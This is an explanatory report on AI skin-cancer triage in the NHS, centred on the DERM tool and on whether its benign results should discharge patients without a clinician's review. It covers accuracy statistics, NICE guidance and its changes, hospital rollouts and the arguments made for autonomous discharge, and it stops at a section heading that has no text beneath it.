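# Whether AI triage decisions that discharge patients require clinician review

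## How an AI triage tool comes to discharge a patient

An AI triage tool is software that sorts patients by how soon they need a specialist, usually from an image. Ordinarily, the software advises a clinician, who looks at the same image and decides. Some tools now end a patient's urgent referral when they classify the image as benign or normal, without a clinician having looked at the image. This is called autonomous discharge, and people disagree about whether a clinician should check each case before the discharge takes effect.

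The leading example is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. It assesses skin lesions (moles, growths, sores and other marks that might be cancer). Hospitals in the English National Health Service (NHS) use it on people whose GP suspects skin cancer. Under Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026), a hospital may act on DERM's output without human review or have a second reader check it first.

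The volume of referrals explains the interest. GPs put more than 650,000 people on the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 people waited longer than the standard 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Committee discussion*, part of the guidance on DERM from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technologies.

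### From the GP to the photograph

GPs score pigmented lesions on a seven-point checklist, described in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), an independent review of the evidence for NICE. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and altered sensation score one each. Three points warrant an urgent referral, so a patient whose mole has grown and begun to itch qualifies. Dermatologists regard this threshold as low, partly because many GPs have no dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens held against the skin.

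The patient then has the mole photographed. Skin Analytics' *The clinical value of AI teledermatology* describes how this works at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London. The patient gets a text message with a link to a questionnaire on medical history, then goes to an imaging hub, where a medical photographer confirms the answers and photographs the lesion with an iPhone and a dermatoscope. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier trial at the same hospital, a healthcare assistant needed about a minute to take the pictures. NHS England recommends that sites obtain the patient's informed consent before DERM analyses anything.

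Some patients leave the AI pathway at this point. Skin Analytics excludes anyone under 18 and any lesion that is ulcerated, already biopsied, hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, or found under a nail, in the eye, or on a mucosal surface, palm or sole. About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are ineligible, according to the company's figures from NHS sites, which NICE cites. Those patients need a dermatologist in the usual way. Most of these exclusions depend on the staff who take the pictures, because the software checks only the type of image, its lighting and its focus, and would not catch a photograph of the wrong mole.

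### From the photograph to the label

DERM works in three steps and normally finishes in under 20 seconds. It checks that the image shows skin and is of the expected type, then that the image is neither too dark nor too blurred, and only then analyses the lesion. If DERM returns no usable result, the patient goes to a clinician. This is uncommon. Skin Analytics reports that, of 117,824 lesions in 2025, staff could not capture a dermoscopic image for 1.0%, 0.7% failed the image checks and 0.2% had technical problems.

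NICE's *The technologies* describes the algorithm as fixed, meaning that it does not update itself as it processes new patients. It analyses only the images and does not use the patient's age, the site of the lesion or any history of change, even where the surrounding computer system has recorded them. The growth and itch that brought this patient onto the pathway therefore do not affect the label. A dermatologist doing the same job by teledermatology, which means assessing the patient remotely from images, would have the referral letter and the history as well as the images.

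The software outputs a suspected diagnosis. The table lists the labels with the company's default target for sensitivity, the share of true cases the software should detect.

| Label | What it refers to | Default target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Possible melanoma | Cancer of the pigment cells; kills more people than all other skin cancers together | 95% |
| Possible squamous cell carcinoma | Common cancer that spreads in up to 5% of cases | 95% |
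| Probable basal cell carcinoma | Commonest skin cancer; rarely spreads but can destroy nearby tissue | 90% |
| Probable Bowen's disease | Very early squamous cell carcinoma, still in the outer skin layer | 90% |
| Probable actinic keratosis | Scaly, sun-damaged patch that can turn into squamous cell carcinoma | 90% |
| Possible atypical naevus | Unusual-looking mole | None listed |
| Benign | Harmless growths, including ordinary moles | None listed |

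A label reads "probable" if its positive predictive value is above 30% and "possible" if it is below. The positive predictive value is the share of lesions with a given label that really are the condition named. A patient with the label "possible melanoma" therefore most likely does not have melanoma.

Each condition has its own threshold, and when a lesion crosses several, DERM returns the most serious condition. In an example from Marsden and colleagues, a lesion that might be either a basal cell carcinoma or a melanoma is labelled melanoma. This rule produces many wrong labels. In their trial, at the settings then in live use, DERM labelled 21 of 46 basal cell carcinomas as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. These errors matter less for triage, because the patients still reach a dermatologist, and the published accuracy figures generally count such lesions as caught. The same rule applies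 across a whole case, so if a patient has three lesions and one gets a suspicious label, a specialist reviews the case.

If the tool gives any label except benign, the images go to an NHS dermatologist, who may book surgery, arrange an appointment or discharge the patient. If the label is benign and no one reviews it, the hospital's system can issue the discharge letter automatically. The GP also receives the result. The letter includes safety-netting advice on which changes should prompt the patient to return. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026), written for a version that people use to check their own skin, gives an example of such advice, telling users to seek help if the lesion changes in size, shape or colour, becomes painful, bleeds or continues to cause concern. It also warns of a small risk that a cancer could be missed.

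### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose 1,000 lesions reach the software and 60 of them are cancers, in line with the 6% above. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test flags. It was 97% in the company's NHS data, so the software flags 58 of the 60 and misses about two. Specificity is the share of cancer-free lesions that the test clears. Suppose it is 70%, close to the lowest figure that NICE quotes from a study at two hospital trusts. The software then clears 658 of the 940 cancer-free lesions and wrongly flags the other 282.

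| | Flagged | Discharged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| No cancer | 282 | 658 | 940 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of discharged lesions that are free of cancer. Here it is 658 out of 660, or 99.7%.

The 99.7% NPV is less impressive than it looks, because 94% of the whole group is free of cancer. Discharging 660 of the 1,000 patients at random would therefore give an NPV of about 94%, even though it would send home about 40 people with cancer where the software sends home two. A tool that missed half of all cancers at the same specificity would still have an NPV of nearly 96%. The rarer the disease, the higher the NPV, even if the test is no better. Anyone who quotes a high NPV as evidence of safety should also give the sensitivity or the number of cancers among the people discharged.

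Real services discharge a smaller share than 66%. NHS England expects DERM to take around 30% of cases off the pathway. Part of the gap is due to ineligible lesions and to the labels for precancers and atypical moles, which keep a patient on the pathway even though the lesion is not a cancer.

### Moving the threshold

Sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the threshold chosen for calling a lesion suspicious. With a lower threshold, the software flags more cancers but also more harmless lesions.

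Marsden and colleagues, some of them Skin Analytics staff, show the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity in real patients. They ran one version of DERM at different settings on 789 lesions, 67 of them cancers. At a setting chosen to match the sensitivity they expected of dermatologists, DERM flagged 61 cancers and 121 other lesions (sensitivity 91.0%, specificity 83.2%). At the more cautious setting then in live use, it flagged 63 cancers and 193 other lesions (sensitivity 94.0%, specificity 73.3%). The more cautious setting therefore caught two more cancers and raised 72 more false alarms, though with numbers this small the ratio is only a rough guide. One of the two cancers was a melanoma that the dermatologist reading the images had also judged harmless. The NPV barely reflected the change, rising from 99.0% to 99.2%.

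The right setting can't be determined by engineering, because it depends on how many unnecessary appointments a service will accept to find one more cancer. Skin Analytics has tuned three settings and starts every hospital on the standard one. The company and the hospital must both agree to any change.

### Why a wrong discharge is harder to put right

Specialists re-examine whatever the software flags, so a dermatologist or pathologist corrects each of the 282 needless referrals, though the patient first goes through an appointment, some worry and perhaps a biopsy. With the two missed cancers, the patient goes home with a letter giving the all-clear, and nobody looks again unless the patient notices a change, takes it seriously despite the letter and goes back to the GP.

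How much the delay matters depends on the cancer. Basal cell carcinoma usually doesn't spread, though it can do serious local damage if left for long. Delay is much more dangerous with melanoma, for which Walton and colleagues give a five-year survival of almost 100% at stage 1 and 30% at stage 4.

Wrong discharges are also hard to count. Every accuracy study needs a reference standard, which it treats as the truth about each lesion. This is often a biopsy for a flagged lesion, but usually a dermatologist's opinion of the images for a discharged one. In the DERM studies that Walton and colleagues reviewed, patients whom a dermatologist discharged had no further tests. Cancers among the less thoroughly checked cases therefore go uncounted, an error called verification bias. In the example, two further undetected cancers among the 660 discharged would make the true sensitivity about 94% rather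 than 97%.

The bias can make dermatologists look more accurate than they are as easily as it can software. In the Chelsea and Westminster trial, dermatologists had discharged 35 lesions that DERM classed as malignant at its live settings, and nobody followed those up. An evaluation at four NHS sites looked for wrong discharges after a dermatologist's check. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary from a publicly funded research collaboration, reports no evidence of wrong discharges, judging by patients who returned within six months. That is some reassurance, but this method would miss any cancer that had not yet changed enough to worry the patient.

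### Four ways to place the clinician

Hospitals can guard against missed cancers by having a clinician review the AI's benign labels before discharge letters go out. There are four arrangements, which differ in how many of the proposed discharges a clinician sees.

In the most cautious arrangement, a clinician reads every case. This is ordinary teledermatology, whether or not the clinician also sees an AI result as advice. The 1,000 lesions above would require 1,000 readings.

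With a second read, the flagged lesions go to the hospital's dermatologists as before, and another dermatologist checks every lesion that the software would discharge. The second reader may work for the company, which according to NICE charges £17 a case for this on top of £30 for the DERM assessment. If the reader agrees with the software, the discharge goes ahead. If not, the reader overturns it and the case joins the flagged ones. The overturn rate is the share of proposed discharges that the second reader overturns, and it was 36% at the four sites in the evaluation. At that rate, about 238 of the 660 proposed discharges would go on for further assessment. At most two of those can be the missed cancers, so an overturn does not prove that the software was wrong. Every lesion still gets a human reading, and the overturned ones get two, for a total of about 1,238 readings.

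A hospital can also have clinicians review some of the proposed discharges and let the rest proceed without review. NICE's *Recommendations* require a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin, on whom there is little data. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that the company's platform can automatically send a proposed discharge to a clinician if the patient has skin of type 5 or 6, the darkest types on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The company says these cases make up 2–4% of patients.

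Under autonomous discharge, dermatologists review only the 340 flagged lesions. The other 660 patients get discharge letters, and the two of them who have cancer depend on the safety-netting advice to know when to seek care again.

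## Where AI discharges patients with skin lesions in the NHS

Two London hospitals, Chelsea and Westminster and West Middlesex, have said publicly that they discharge patients in this way. One NHS trust runs both. All 18 trusts in South East England are due to follow under a rollout that started in autumn 2026. Many other hospitals use DERM, but Skin Analytics' published totals do not separate those that discharge autonomously from those that keep a second read.

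### From the first pilots to autonomous discharge

NHS hospitals have used DERM since 2020, beginning with pilots in Birmingham. In the early services, a second reader checked cases DERM had marked for discharge. NICE's full guidance on DERM, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), cites 2023 results from two trusts with this check. The four sites in the evaluation described above also had a second reader. NICE also cites interviews with 18 health professionals at four trusts, who found the human check reassuring but would accept losing it eventually if the data supported this.

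In 2024, nine trusts secured £2 million from NHS England's cancer programme to introduce DERM, according to Medical Device Network's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool*.

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital began using DERM in 2022. In February 2025, Skin Analytics obtained European certification for DERM to make clinical decisions on its own. On 25 March, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust announced that it was using DERM to identify harmless lesions "without requiring a review from the dermatology team" (*Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with world-first autonomous AI technology*, 2025). In July, it announced the same arrangement, "without input from a dermatologist", at its other hospital (*West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, 2025).

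The first phrase is ambiguous, because a hospital whose second readers work for Skin Analytics could also say that its own dermatology team reviews nothing. In this case, Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI in action* (2025) removes the doubt by distinguishing the trust's autonomous pathway from "AI with review". For other hospitals, a reader would need to ask who, if anyone, looks at the benign cases.

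At West Middlesex, patients whose referral ends with DERM's result get a letter within two weeks, although the trust says they are often reassured the same day.

Chelsea and Westminster was unusually well prepared to be the first trust to do without clinician review. It had run teledermatology since 2017 and hosted the trial by Marsden and colleagues, and more than 10,000 patients had gone through its DERM service by the time it dropped the check. A trust without this experience gets the same software, but its photographers are new to the list of lesions they must exclude, and its dermatologists have no record of their own disagreements with DERM to consult.

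### What "uses DERM" leaves open

By August 2024 Skin Analytics had seen more than 116,000 NHS patients. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 25 English trusts were using the company's DERM software by October 2026, and that the company said it had assessed more than 250,000 patients. If Chelsea and Westminster was the first hospital in the world to let DERM discharge patients without clinician review, as the trust says, then a large part of that total was assessed before any hospital did so, and the figure should not be read as experience of autonomous discharge.

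Practice can also vary within a single hospital. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the first three months of DERM's use at a specialist dermatology department in North West England. The researchers recorded whether a person had reviewed the AI's diagnosis, which suggests that some diagnoses were reviewed and others were not.

The table shows what each group of sites does, or did when researchers studied it. Some sites with a second read may have dropped it since.

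| Site | What happens to a benign result |
|---|---|
| Chelsea and Westminster Hospital | Autonomous discharge, announced March 2025 |
| West Middlesex University Hospital | Autonomous discharge, announced July 2025 |
| 18 trusts in South East England | Autonomous discharge planned, from autumn 2026 |
| Two trusts with results from 2023 | Second read at the time |
| Four sites in the publicly funded evaluation | Second read at the time |
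| One department in North West England | Human review apparently varied by case |
| Other trusts among the 25 | Company totals do not distinguish |

### The South East rollout

Skin Analytics announced the South East rollout on 7 October 2026 and called it the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. The three-year rollout covers 9 million people. The company estimates from modelling for the region that hospitals could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment. Stanciuc reports that neither the company nor the NHS has given the value of the contract.

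Adding the 18 trusts to the existing 25 would overstate the total because the two groups overlap. Amersham Hospital in Buckinghamshire, in the South East region, was already using DERM in June 2026, when one of its consultants praised the software in a company press release. For a trust like that, the main change may be the removal of the check.

A "live" site may still have dermatologists check the AI's benign results before letting it work autonomously. NHS England advises each new site to consider starting with this second read, and any of the 18 may do so. A patient in Kent or Hampshire this winter could therefore get a benign result that a dermatologist has checked, or one that nobody has, depending on which stage the local trust has reached.

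### How NICE came to allow it

In a consultation draft issued in August 2024, NICE's committee initially called for more research before the NHS could use either DERM or Moleanalyzer pro, a tool that helps clinicians decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion. Until then, hospitals that wanted the tools would need funding from the companies, research grants or other sources outside core NHS budgets. The committee said some of the evidence on DERM without a clinician raised concerns about missed or delayed cancer diagnoses. A second read might reduce that risk, but the committee was unsure whether a service with second reads would save staff time.

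Skin Analytics and NHS England both objected in comments that NICE published with its replies. Skin Analytics argued that the committee had misunderstood when DERM is used. DERM assesses patients before the hospital's teledermatologists do, so it reduces their work, whereas teledermatology alone needs a dermatologist for every case. NHS England made a similar argument and asked to oversee a controlled adoption. A University of Birmingham research team agreed that more evidence was needed but thought that, for many uses, researchers should continue gathering it after hospitals had started using the tool, particularly for darker skin.

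People whom NICE does not name then asked for resolution, its procedure for those who believe it has broken its own published process. A panel considered whether the committee had given proper weight to the views of patients and staff, the likely benefits and risks of using DERM while data was being collected, and the steps proposed to keep that use safe.

The panel relied on findings the committee had already accepted. Patients and professionals showed some acceptance of DERM, and using it without review could roughly halve the referrals that reach a dermatologist on the urgent pathway. There were open questions about overall capacity and about black and brown skin, but there were ways to reduce the risks. The panel decided that these findings should have led to a recommendation for use while further evidence was collected, under the framework for early value assessment (NICE's route for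 promising technologies with limited evidence). NICE amended the recommendations accordingly.

| | Draft, August 2024 | Final guidance, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NHS use of DERM | After more research | Now, for three years, while evidence is collected |
| Funding | Company, research or other non-core money | Core NHS funding |
| Missed cancers | Some evidence raises concerns | No evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists |
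| Clinician's check | Research to compare use with and without it | For black or brown skin, and otherwise "when necessary" |
| Moleanalyzer pro | More research | Outside the scope |

The change of recommendation is therefore weaker support for autonomous discharge than it appears. The panel ruled on whether the committee had followed the framework and did not run a new study of missed cancers. The panel also overstated one finding. It noted that DERM "would not miss more cancers" than a dermatologist looking at individual lesions, but the committee had said earlier in the same guidance that neither of the two main comparative studies tested for equivalence, so equal sensitivity was not certain.

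The ruling did settle, as a matter of policy, that the NHS may gather the rest of the evidence from patients in routine care, because the evidence so far is limited but encouraging and there is a shortage of dermatologists.

### What NICE's conditions require

NICE published the final guidance (HTE24) on 1 May 2025. Teledermatology services may use DERM to assess and triage lesions in adults on the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway, provided that the evidence NICE asked for is being generated and DERM has the appropriate regulatory approval, including NHS England's approval for digital technology. The evidence period lasts three years. Skin Analytics must confirm that agreements to collect the data are in place and show NICE every year that the work is going to plan. If it is not, NICE may revise or withdraw the guidance. At the end of the three years, the company submits its evidence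 and NICE decides whether the NHS can adopt DERM routinely.

NICE requires a clinician's review only for patients with black or brown skin. For patients in general, it asks for regular monitoring of DERM's performance and for "additional protocols when necessary", such as a national governance framework for local oversight or a review by a healthcare professional.

NICE does not define "when necessary" in its recommendations or say who decides, so in practice each hospital chooses. A hospital can follow the guidance whether it reviews only patients with black or brown skin or reviews everybody. NICE has approved autonomous discharge, except for patients with black or brown skin, but it has not advised hospitals to stop reviewing the AI's decisions. It specifies only that the reviewer be a healthcare professional, so they need not be a dermatologist.

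The exception for black or brown skin does not cover patients with type 4 skin on the Fitzpatrick scale. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) defines black or brown skin as types 5 and 6. NICE defines white skin as types 1 to 3 and says most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. Little of the evidence comes from patients with type 4 skin, and no rule requires anyone to review their results.

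Skin Analytics reads the conditions narrowly. It tells hospitals that only the company has a duty to generate evidence and that individual sites need not take part unless they agree to. It describes the measures against missed cancers as guidance that each hospital can consider locally, though it offers the automatic routing described above for patients with darker skin. NICE says that professionals should take its guidance fully into account but remain responsible for decisions about individual patients.

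In March 2026 NICE renumbered the guidance HTG746 and changed the evidence it requires from the company, but left the recommendations unchanged. According to NICE's note of the changes, a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology is now supporting evidence, whereas it had been essential for a future recommendation. NICE also asked for data from services that let DERM discharge patients without clinician review and from those that keep the review.

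### NHS England's advice and the 10-Year Plan

NHS England welcomed the guidance and added a sequence that NICE's recommendations lack. It said a new site should consider starting with a second read and can move to autonomous use once it has "local confidence in implementation practices". It also said patients with black or brown skin should have a second read for the whole three years. NHS England promised template consent forms, patient leaflets and an independent group to advise on which data to collect.

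The consent forms and leaflets were meant to be part of a national toolkit, which NHS England published on 9 December 2025 on a website for NHS staff. According to Skin Analytics, the toolkit covers five stages, from initiation to "sustainability", and repeats the advice to start with a second read. The company says a hospital can complete the rollout in a few weeks with these templates and help from the company's support staff.

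The advice gives no number of cases or error rate at which a hospital should feel confident. Skin Analytics and NICE also don't fully agree on the purpose of the opening phase. Skin Analytics presents it as a chance for staff to practise taking good images and applying the exclusion criteria, and says that DERM's performance "is not in question". Under NICE's plan, dermatologists may use a second read for an agreed number of cases to find out whether they can deploy the technology safely at all. If the company is right, a few weeks of good images would be enough, but testing safety requires more evidence. With cancers in about 6% of referrals and a sensitivity near 97%, a hospital would have to review several hundred referrals to expect one missed cancer, so a short trial could easily find none.

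The government's 10-Year Health Plan for the NHS, *Fit for the Future*, as quoted by Skin Analytics, states that AI triage "will be standard practice in dermatology pathways by 2028 to 2029", subject to NICE approval. A hospital could use AI triage and still require a second read on every discharge, so the quoted commitment is not a target for autonomous discharge.

NICE's three-year evidence period ends in May 2028, after which it still has to review the company's evidence, so its decision would come at about the time AI triage is due to become normal practice everywhere under the plan. The South East rollout is due to last until about autumn 2029, more than a year after the evidence period ends. NICE anticipated this kind of problem and told the NHS to take into account, when negotiating contract lengths, that its recommendations may change.

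### Phones, pharmacies and other countries

NICE assessed AI only for use after a GP has referred the patient. Its recommendation does not cover the services that Skin Analytics also runs in primary care, before any referral to a hospital. The company sees no regulatory barrier to running these services.

In June 2026 Skin Analytics unveiled DERM Zero, a version certified in the European Union for use on a smartphone without a dermatoscope. According to Skin Analytics (2026), the user takes one photograph showing where the mole is and another close up, on any of 33 phone models. Within seconds the app reports either that no further action is needed or that the person should see a specialist. The company intends it for GP surgeries, pharmacies and community settings, and said it was working with European partners to make it available from that month.

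This is the other form of autonomous discharge, in which a benign result prevents a referral instead of ending one. The setting differs from the hospital in ways that affect safety. A patient in a pharmacy may not have seen a GP, so there may be no referral letter or record of a clinician's suspicion. The user may also have to apply the exclusions that trained staff apply in the hospital. The company cited six years of NHS use and studies of DERM in support of DERM Zero. The NHS experience comes from dermoscopic images, and only tests on ordinary phone photographs can show how well it applies to them.

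No other national health system appears to let AI end urgent skin cancer referrals without a clinician, though this is inferred from the absence of reports and a small pilot abroad could have been missed. *Autonomer KI-Agent könnte Kapazitäten für Tausende dermatologischer Termine schaffen* (2026), published in Germany's main medical journal, Deutsches Ärzteblatt, described the practice as a British development. Skin Analytics says that DERM is the only AI certified for autonomous use of this kind.

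The best-known alternatives leave the decision with a person. DermaSensor, a handheld device that measures how skin tissue scatters light, is authorised in the United States for primary care doctors, who use the result to help decide whether to refer. It has a European certificate for a similar role, and its makers plan a feasibility study in the NHS, according to Industrial News' *DermaSensor secures CE mark for detection device*. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that the device detected 95.5% of cancers in its main trial, but its specificity was only 20.7–32.5%. It would be poorly suited to discharging patients because it would clear no more than about a third of harmless lesions.

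SkinVision, a phone app on sale in the European Union, is for members of the public. A reassuring result might persuade someone not to see a doctor, but that person usually has no referral for it to cancel. MetaOptima's DermDx is closer to DERM: it sorts dermoscopic images into low and high risk. Researchers tested it on 1,024 lesions from an NHS suspected skin cancer pathway, and it flagged 296 of the 298 confirmed cancers (99.3%), according to the vendor's summary in DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026). MetaOptima presents DermDx as support for clinicians' decisions, even though this sensitivity is higher than the figure Skin Analytics reports for DERM.

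## The case for discharge without clinician review

Skin Analytics, NHS England and some clinicians who use DERM believe hospitals can safely stop checking its benign results. They made their case most fully in 2024, in comments on NICE's draft guidance and in NHS England's report *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, written by the consultancy Edge Health.

These supporters of autonomous use all have an interest in the outcome. Skin Analytics sells DERM, and told NICE that autonomous use "offers the only viable option to increase capacity". NHS England, which commissioned Edge Health's report, has to bring down waiting lists and had already paid for trusts to introduce the tool. The clinicians had adopted DERM in their own departments. One, whom NICE does not name, works at a trust that has run teledermatology since 2017 and had signed a contract for DERM. That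 description fits Chelsea and Westminster. Lucy Thomas, a consultant there who spoke in a webinar on the autonomous pathway, sits on Skin Analytics' clinical advisory board, according to the company.

Another clinician, from rural East Anglia, told NICE that the trust's dermatologists had stopped doing second reads in early September 2024 and now used "the AI autonomous pathway". If the company's own readers did not take over the check, the trust had stopped clinician review six months before Chelsea and Westminster announced its "world-first".

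NHS England's support is conditional, since it advises new sites to consider starting with a second read. In NHS England's *Exploring the future*, Julia Schofield, a consultant dermatologist who led the organisation's work on dermatology outpatients until May 2024, added the conditions that patients get safety-netting advice and, six months after discharge, a text message reminding them to look at the lesion and telling them how to return.

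### Dermatologists miss cancers too

The first argument is that a hospital should compare DERM with the dermatologists who make these decisions now, and who also miss cancers. If DERM misses no more cancers than they do, patients are no worse off when it discharges them on its own. A co-author of the Chelsea and Westminster trial, who declared that interest, told NICE that "100% sensitivity is simply not achievable because of the nature of the disease".

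Skin Analytics supported this argument with published figures. Dermatologists who examined patients in person with a dermatoscope had a sensitivity for melanoma of 92% in one large review and 73% in a more recent study. DERM's sensitivity was 95% in the company's NHS data (631 of 664 melanomas). Edge Health compared predictive values instead and concluded that DERM was at least as good as dermatologists in face-to-face clinics. It suggested a negative predictive value of 99% as a target for such tools.

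The clinician at the trust with the long-running teledermatology service reported that DERM had missed six cancers, three of them early melanomas, in more than 12,000 patients since April 2022. In the latest eight months, staff had noted 18 missed or delayed cancers on pathways without AI, including six invasive melanomas. The clinician called the second count anecdotal. The figures don't show whether DERM or ordinary care is more accurate, because the second count includes delays, comes without a total number of patients, and covers pathways that receive the lesions DERM cannot assess. Still, ordinary care also misses cancers, and hospitals rarely count them.

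The best evidence comes from studies in which DERM and dermatologists assessed the same lesions. NICE relied on two:

| Dermatologists assessed | Sensitivity: DERM | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: DERM | Specificity: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (Chelsea and Westminster trial) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Patients in person (earlier study) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

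The differences in sensitivity are small and point in opposite directions. In the first study, the gap is two cancers out of 67. The trial's co-author conceded that the trial was too small to settle the question, but doubted that a large enough study would be ethical or affordable, because cancers are so rare among referrals. Researchers from Unity Insights and the University of Surrey, who had evaluated DERM, thought it unfair to hold back a new technology because the evidence about current practice is poor. These complaints are reasonable, but equal accuracy is still a plausible assumption that nobody has proved.

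Even if DERM were as accurate as a dermatologist, that would not be enough, because a cancer can be missed at two steps. DERM can discharge the patient, or it can flag the patient for a dermatologist who then discharges them.

Suppose that DERM and the dermatologists each miss three of the 60 cancers in the earlier example. If dermatologists read every case, three people with cancer go home. If DERM discharges patients without review, it sends three home, and the dermatologists may then miss some of the 57 it flagged. The total stays at three if both would miss the same cancers, and rises to six if they would miss entirely different ones. Having dermatologists review DERM's discharges brings the total back to three, because they then see every lesion.

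DERM and clinicians do seem to make different mistakes. Edge Health's report for NHS England analysed 33,693 lesions, of which 835 were melanomas. DERM would have discharged 40 of the melanomas, and clinicians must have sent those for biopsy, because otherwise they would not have been identified. DERM also labelled as melanoma 106 lesions that hospital dermatologists had judged benign from the images. All 106 patients eventually had a biopsy. Edge Health presents these as extra melanomas recognised, but does not state in its text how many the biopsies confirmed.

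The 106 lesions also offer some support for DERM's advocates. Edge Health could not rule out that DERM's label had prompted dermatologists to act urgently on at least 91 of them. If the label makes dermatologists more careful with flagged lesions, the autonomous pathway would miss fewer cancers than the simple sum suggests, and might miss fewer than dermatologists working without AI.

Skin Analytics argued to NICE that it is illogical to count only the melanomas that dermatologists find among DERM's discharges. It said that dermatologists also make mistakes, but nobody runs DERM on the lesions they discharge. That is a good reason to have DERM check those lesions too, but not to end dermatologists' review of DERM's discharges.

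### The patients waiting elsewhere

One argument against clinician review is that it harms other patients by delaying their diagnosis. Dermatologists' time is scarce, and on the urgent pathway they spend most of it on harmless lesions. Meanwhile, other patients have undiagnosed cancers because they are on a slower list. Every hour spent confirming that a lesion is benign makes someone else wait longer. NHS England told NICE, "Only the automated AI can genuinely reduce the clinical workforce burden".

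A 2021 national review found 24% of consultant dermatologist posts vacant, with the equivalent of 508 full-time consultants in post and a shortage of 159. According to Edge Health's report for NHS England, training posts fell from 41 in 2022 to 32 in 2023, and a consultant can take more than 15 years to train, including medical school. The average wait for routine dermatology treatment rose from seven weeks in 2016 to 17 in 2024.

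The claim that 94% of urgent referrals are not cancer agrees with NHS England data, in which 6.2% of urgent skin referrals led to a cancer diagnosis in the year to March 2023. But one commenter told NICE that the 6% covers only melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and estimated that at least 20% of referrals would be cancers if basal cell carcinoma were counted too. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that GPs refer basal cell carcinomas urgently as often as the other two cancers, whereas NHS England's *Skin cancer timed diagnostic pathway* (2018) advises that most should ideally not be on the urgent pathway. Hospital sites in the publicly funded evaluation found cancer, including basal cell carcinoma, in 8.2% of cases. On any of these figures, most of the lesions are not cancer.

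Skin Analytics says that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas is on a non-urgent pathway, where it says 441,000 patients are waiting. The fraction appears to come from the detection rate, which NHS England's *Urgent suspected cancer referrals* defines as the share of patients starting a first cancer treatment who came through an urgent referral. For skin cancer, the rate was 67.4% in the year to March 2023, so about a third of patients came through other routes.

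However, not all of that third came from a waiting list. According to NHS England's *Routes to diagnosis*, patients also reach a diagnosis through emergency care, referral by another hospital consultant or a planned admission, and for some the route is unknown. The table gives the cancer registry's 2018 figures for each of these groups, from *'Get Data Out' Skin* (van Bodegraven, Vernon and colleagues, 2023).

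| Route to diagnosis | Common melanoma | First squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent suspected cancer referral | 62.9% | 48.6% |
| Other GP referral | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Other known routes | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Unknown or unclassified | 7.1% | 8.9% |

The second row most closely matches the company's claim, though it includes some referrals that GPs marked as urgent without using the cancer pathway. Weighted by the number of cases, its average for the two cancers is about 28%, so "one in three" is a modest exaggeration for the two combined and a larger one for melanoma, the more dangerous cancer. The melanoma figure had also been falling. It was 29% in 2013, according to Pulse Today's *GPs urged to refer more suspected skin cancers urgently*.

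NHS England went further than the company, telling NICE that as many as 48% of skin cancers may be found on the routine pathway. Edge Health's report gives the same figure, but describes it as unvalidated and applies it to every route other than the urgent one. The figure of 441,000 appointments also requires caution. Skin Analytics described them in one comment as appointments for non-urgent suspected skin cancer and in another as routine dermatology appointments. The second description is more accurate, because the list includes people with eczema, psoriasis and other conditions.

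Even so, thousands of people a year have a serious skin cancer that their GP did not refer urgently. The company says these patients are disproportionately black or Asian. It reports that 67.3% of white patients with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma are diagnosed on the urgent pathway, compared with 60.6% of Asian patients and 48.9% of black patients. Shorter routine waits would therefore particularly help black and Asian patients, for whom there is the least evidence about DERM.

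The argument is weakest where it assumes that the freed hours go to these patients. The clinician at the long-running teledermatology trust told NICE that DERM and related changes had freed the equivalent of 380 four-hour sessions, which reduced the trust's reliance on expensive outside help with its routine list. That total combines the time saved by autonomous discharges, fewer biopsies, fewer follow-up appointments and a reorganised pathway, so the share due to dropping the review is unknown. Skin Analytics projected from the pilot that autonomous use at Chelsea and Westminster would release up to 30% of consultant appointments.

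Other services saw less benefit. One of the three providers that Edge Health interviewed had cut patient reviews by 20–30% but had not noticed that it could see more patients, though it may have needed fewer extra clinics to clear its backlog. The evaluation at four sites could not determine whether DERM had shortened waits.

The benefit also depends on who does the second read. When Edge Health wrote its report, dermatologists under contract to Skin Analytics were reviewing the benign results. Dropping their review would save a hospital the fee, but it would save the hospital's own dermatologists only the time they spend on cases where a reviewer overturned the AI's result. The contractors could work on NHS waiting lists instead, but the hospital would have no control over whether they did.

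### A check that seldom finds a cancer

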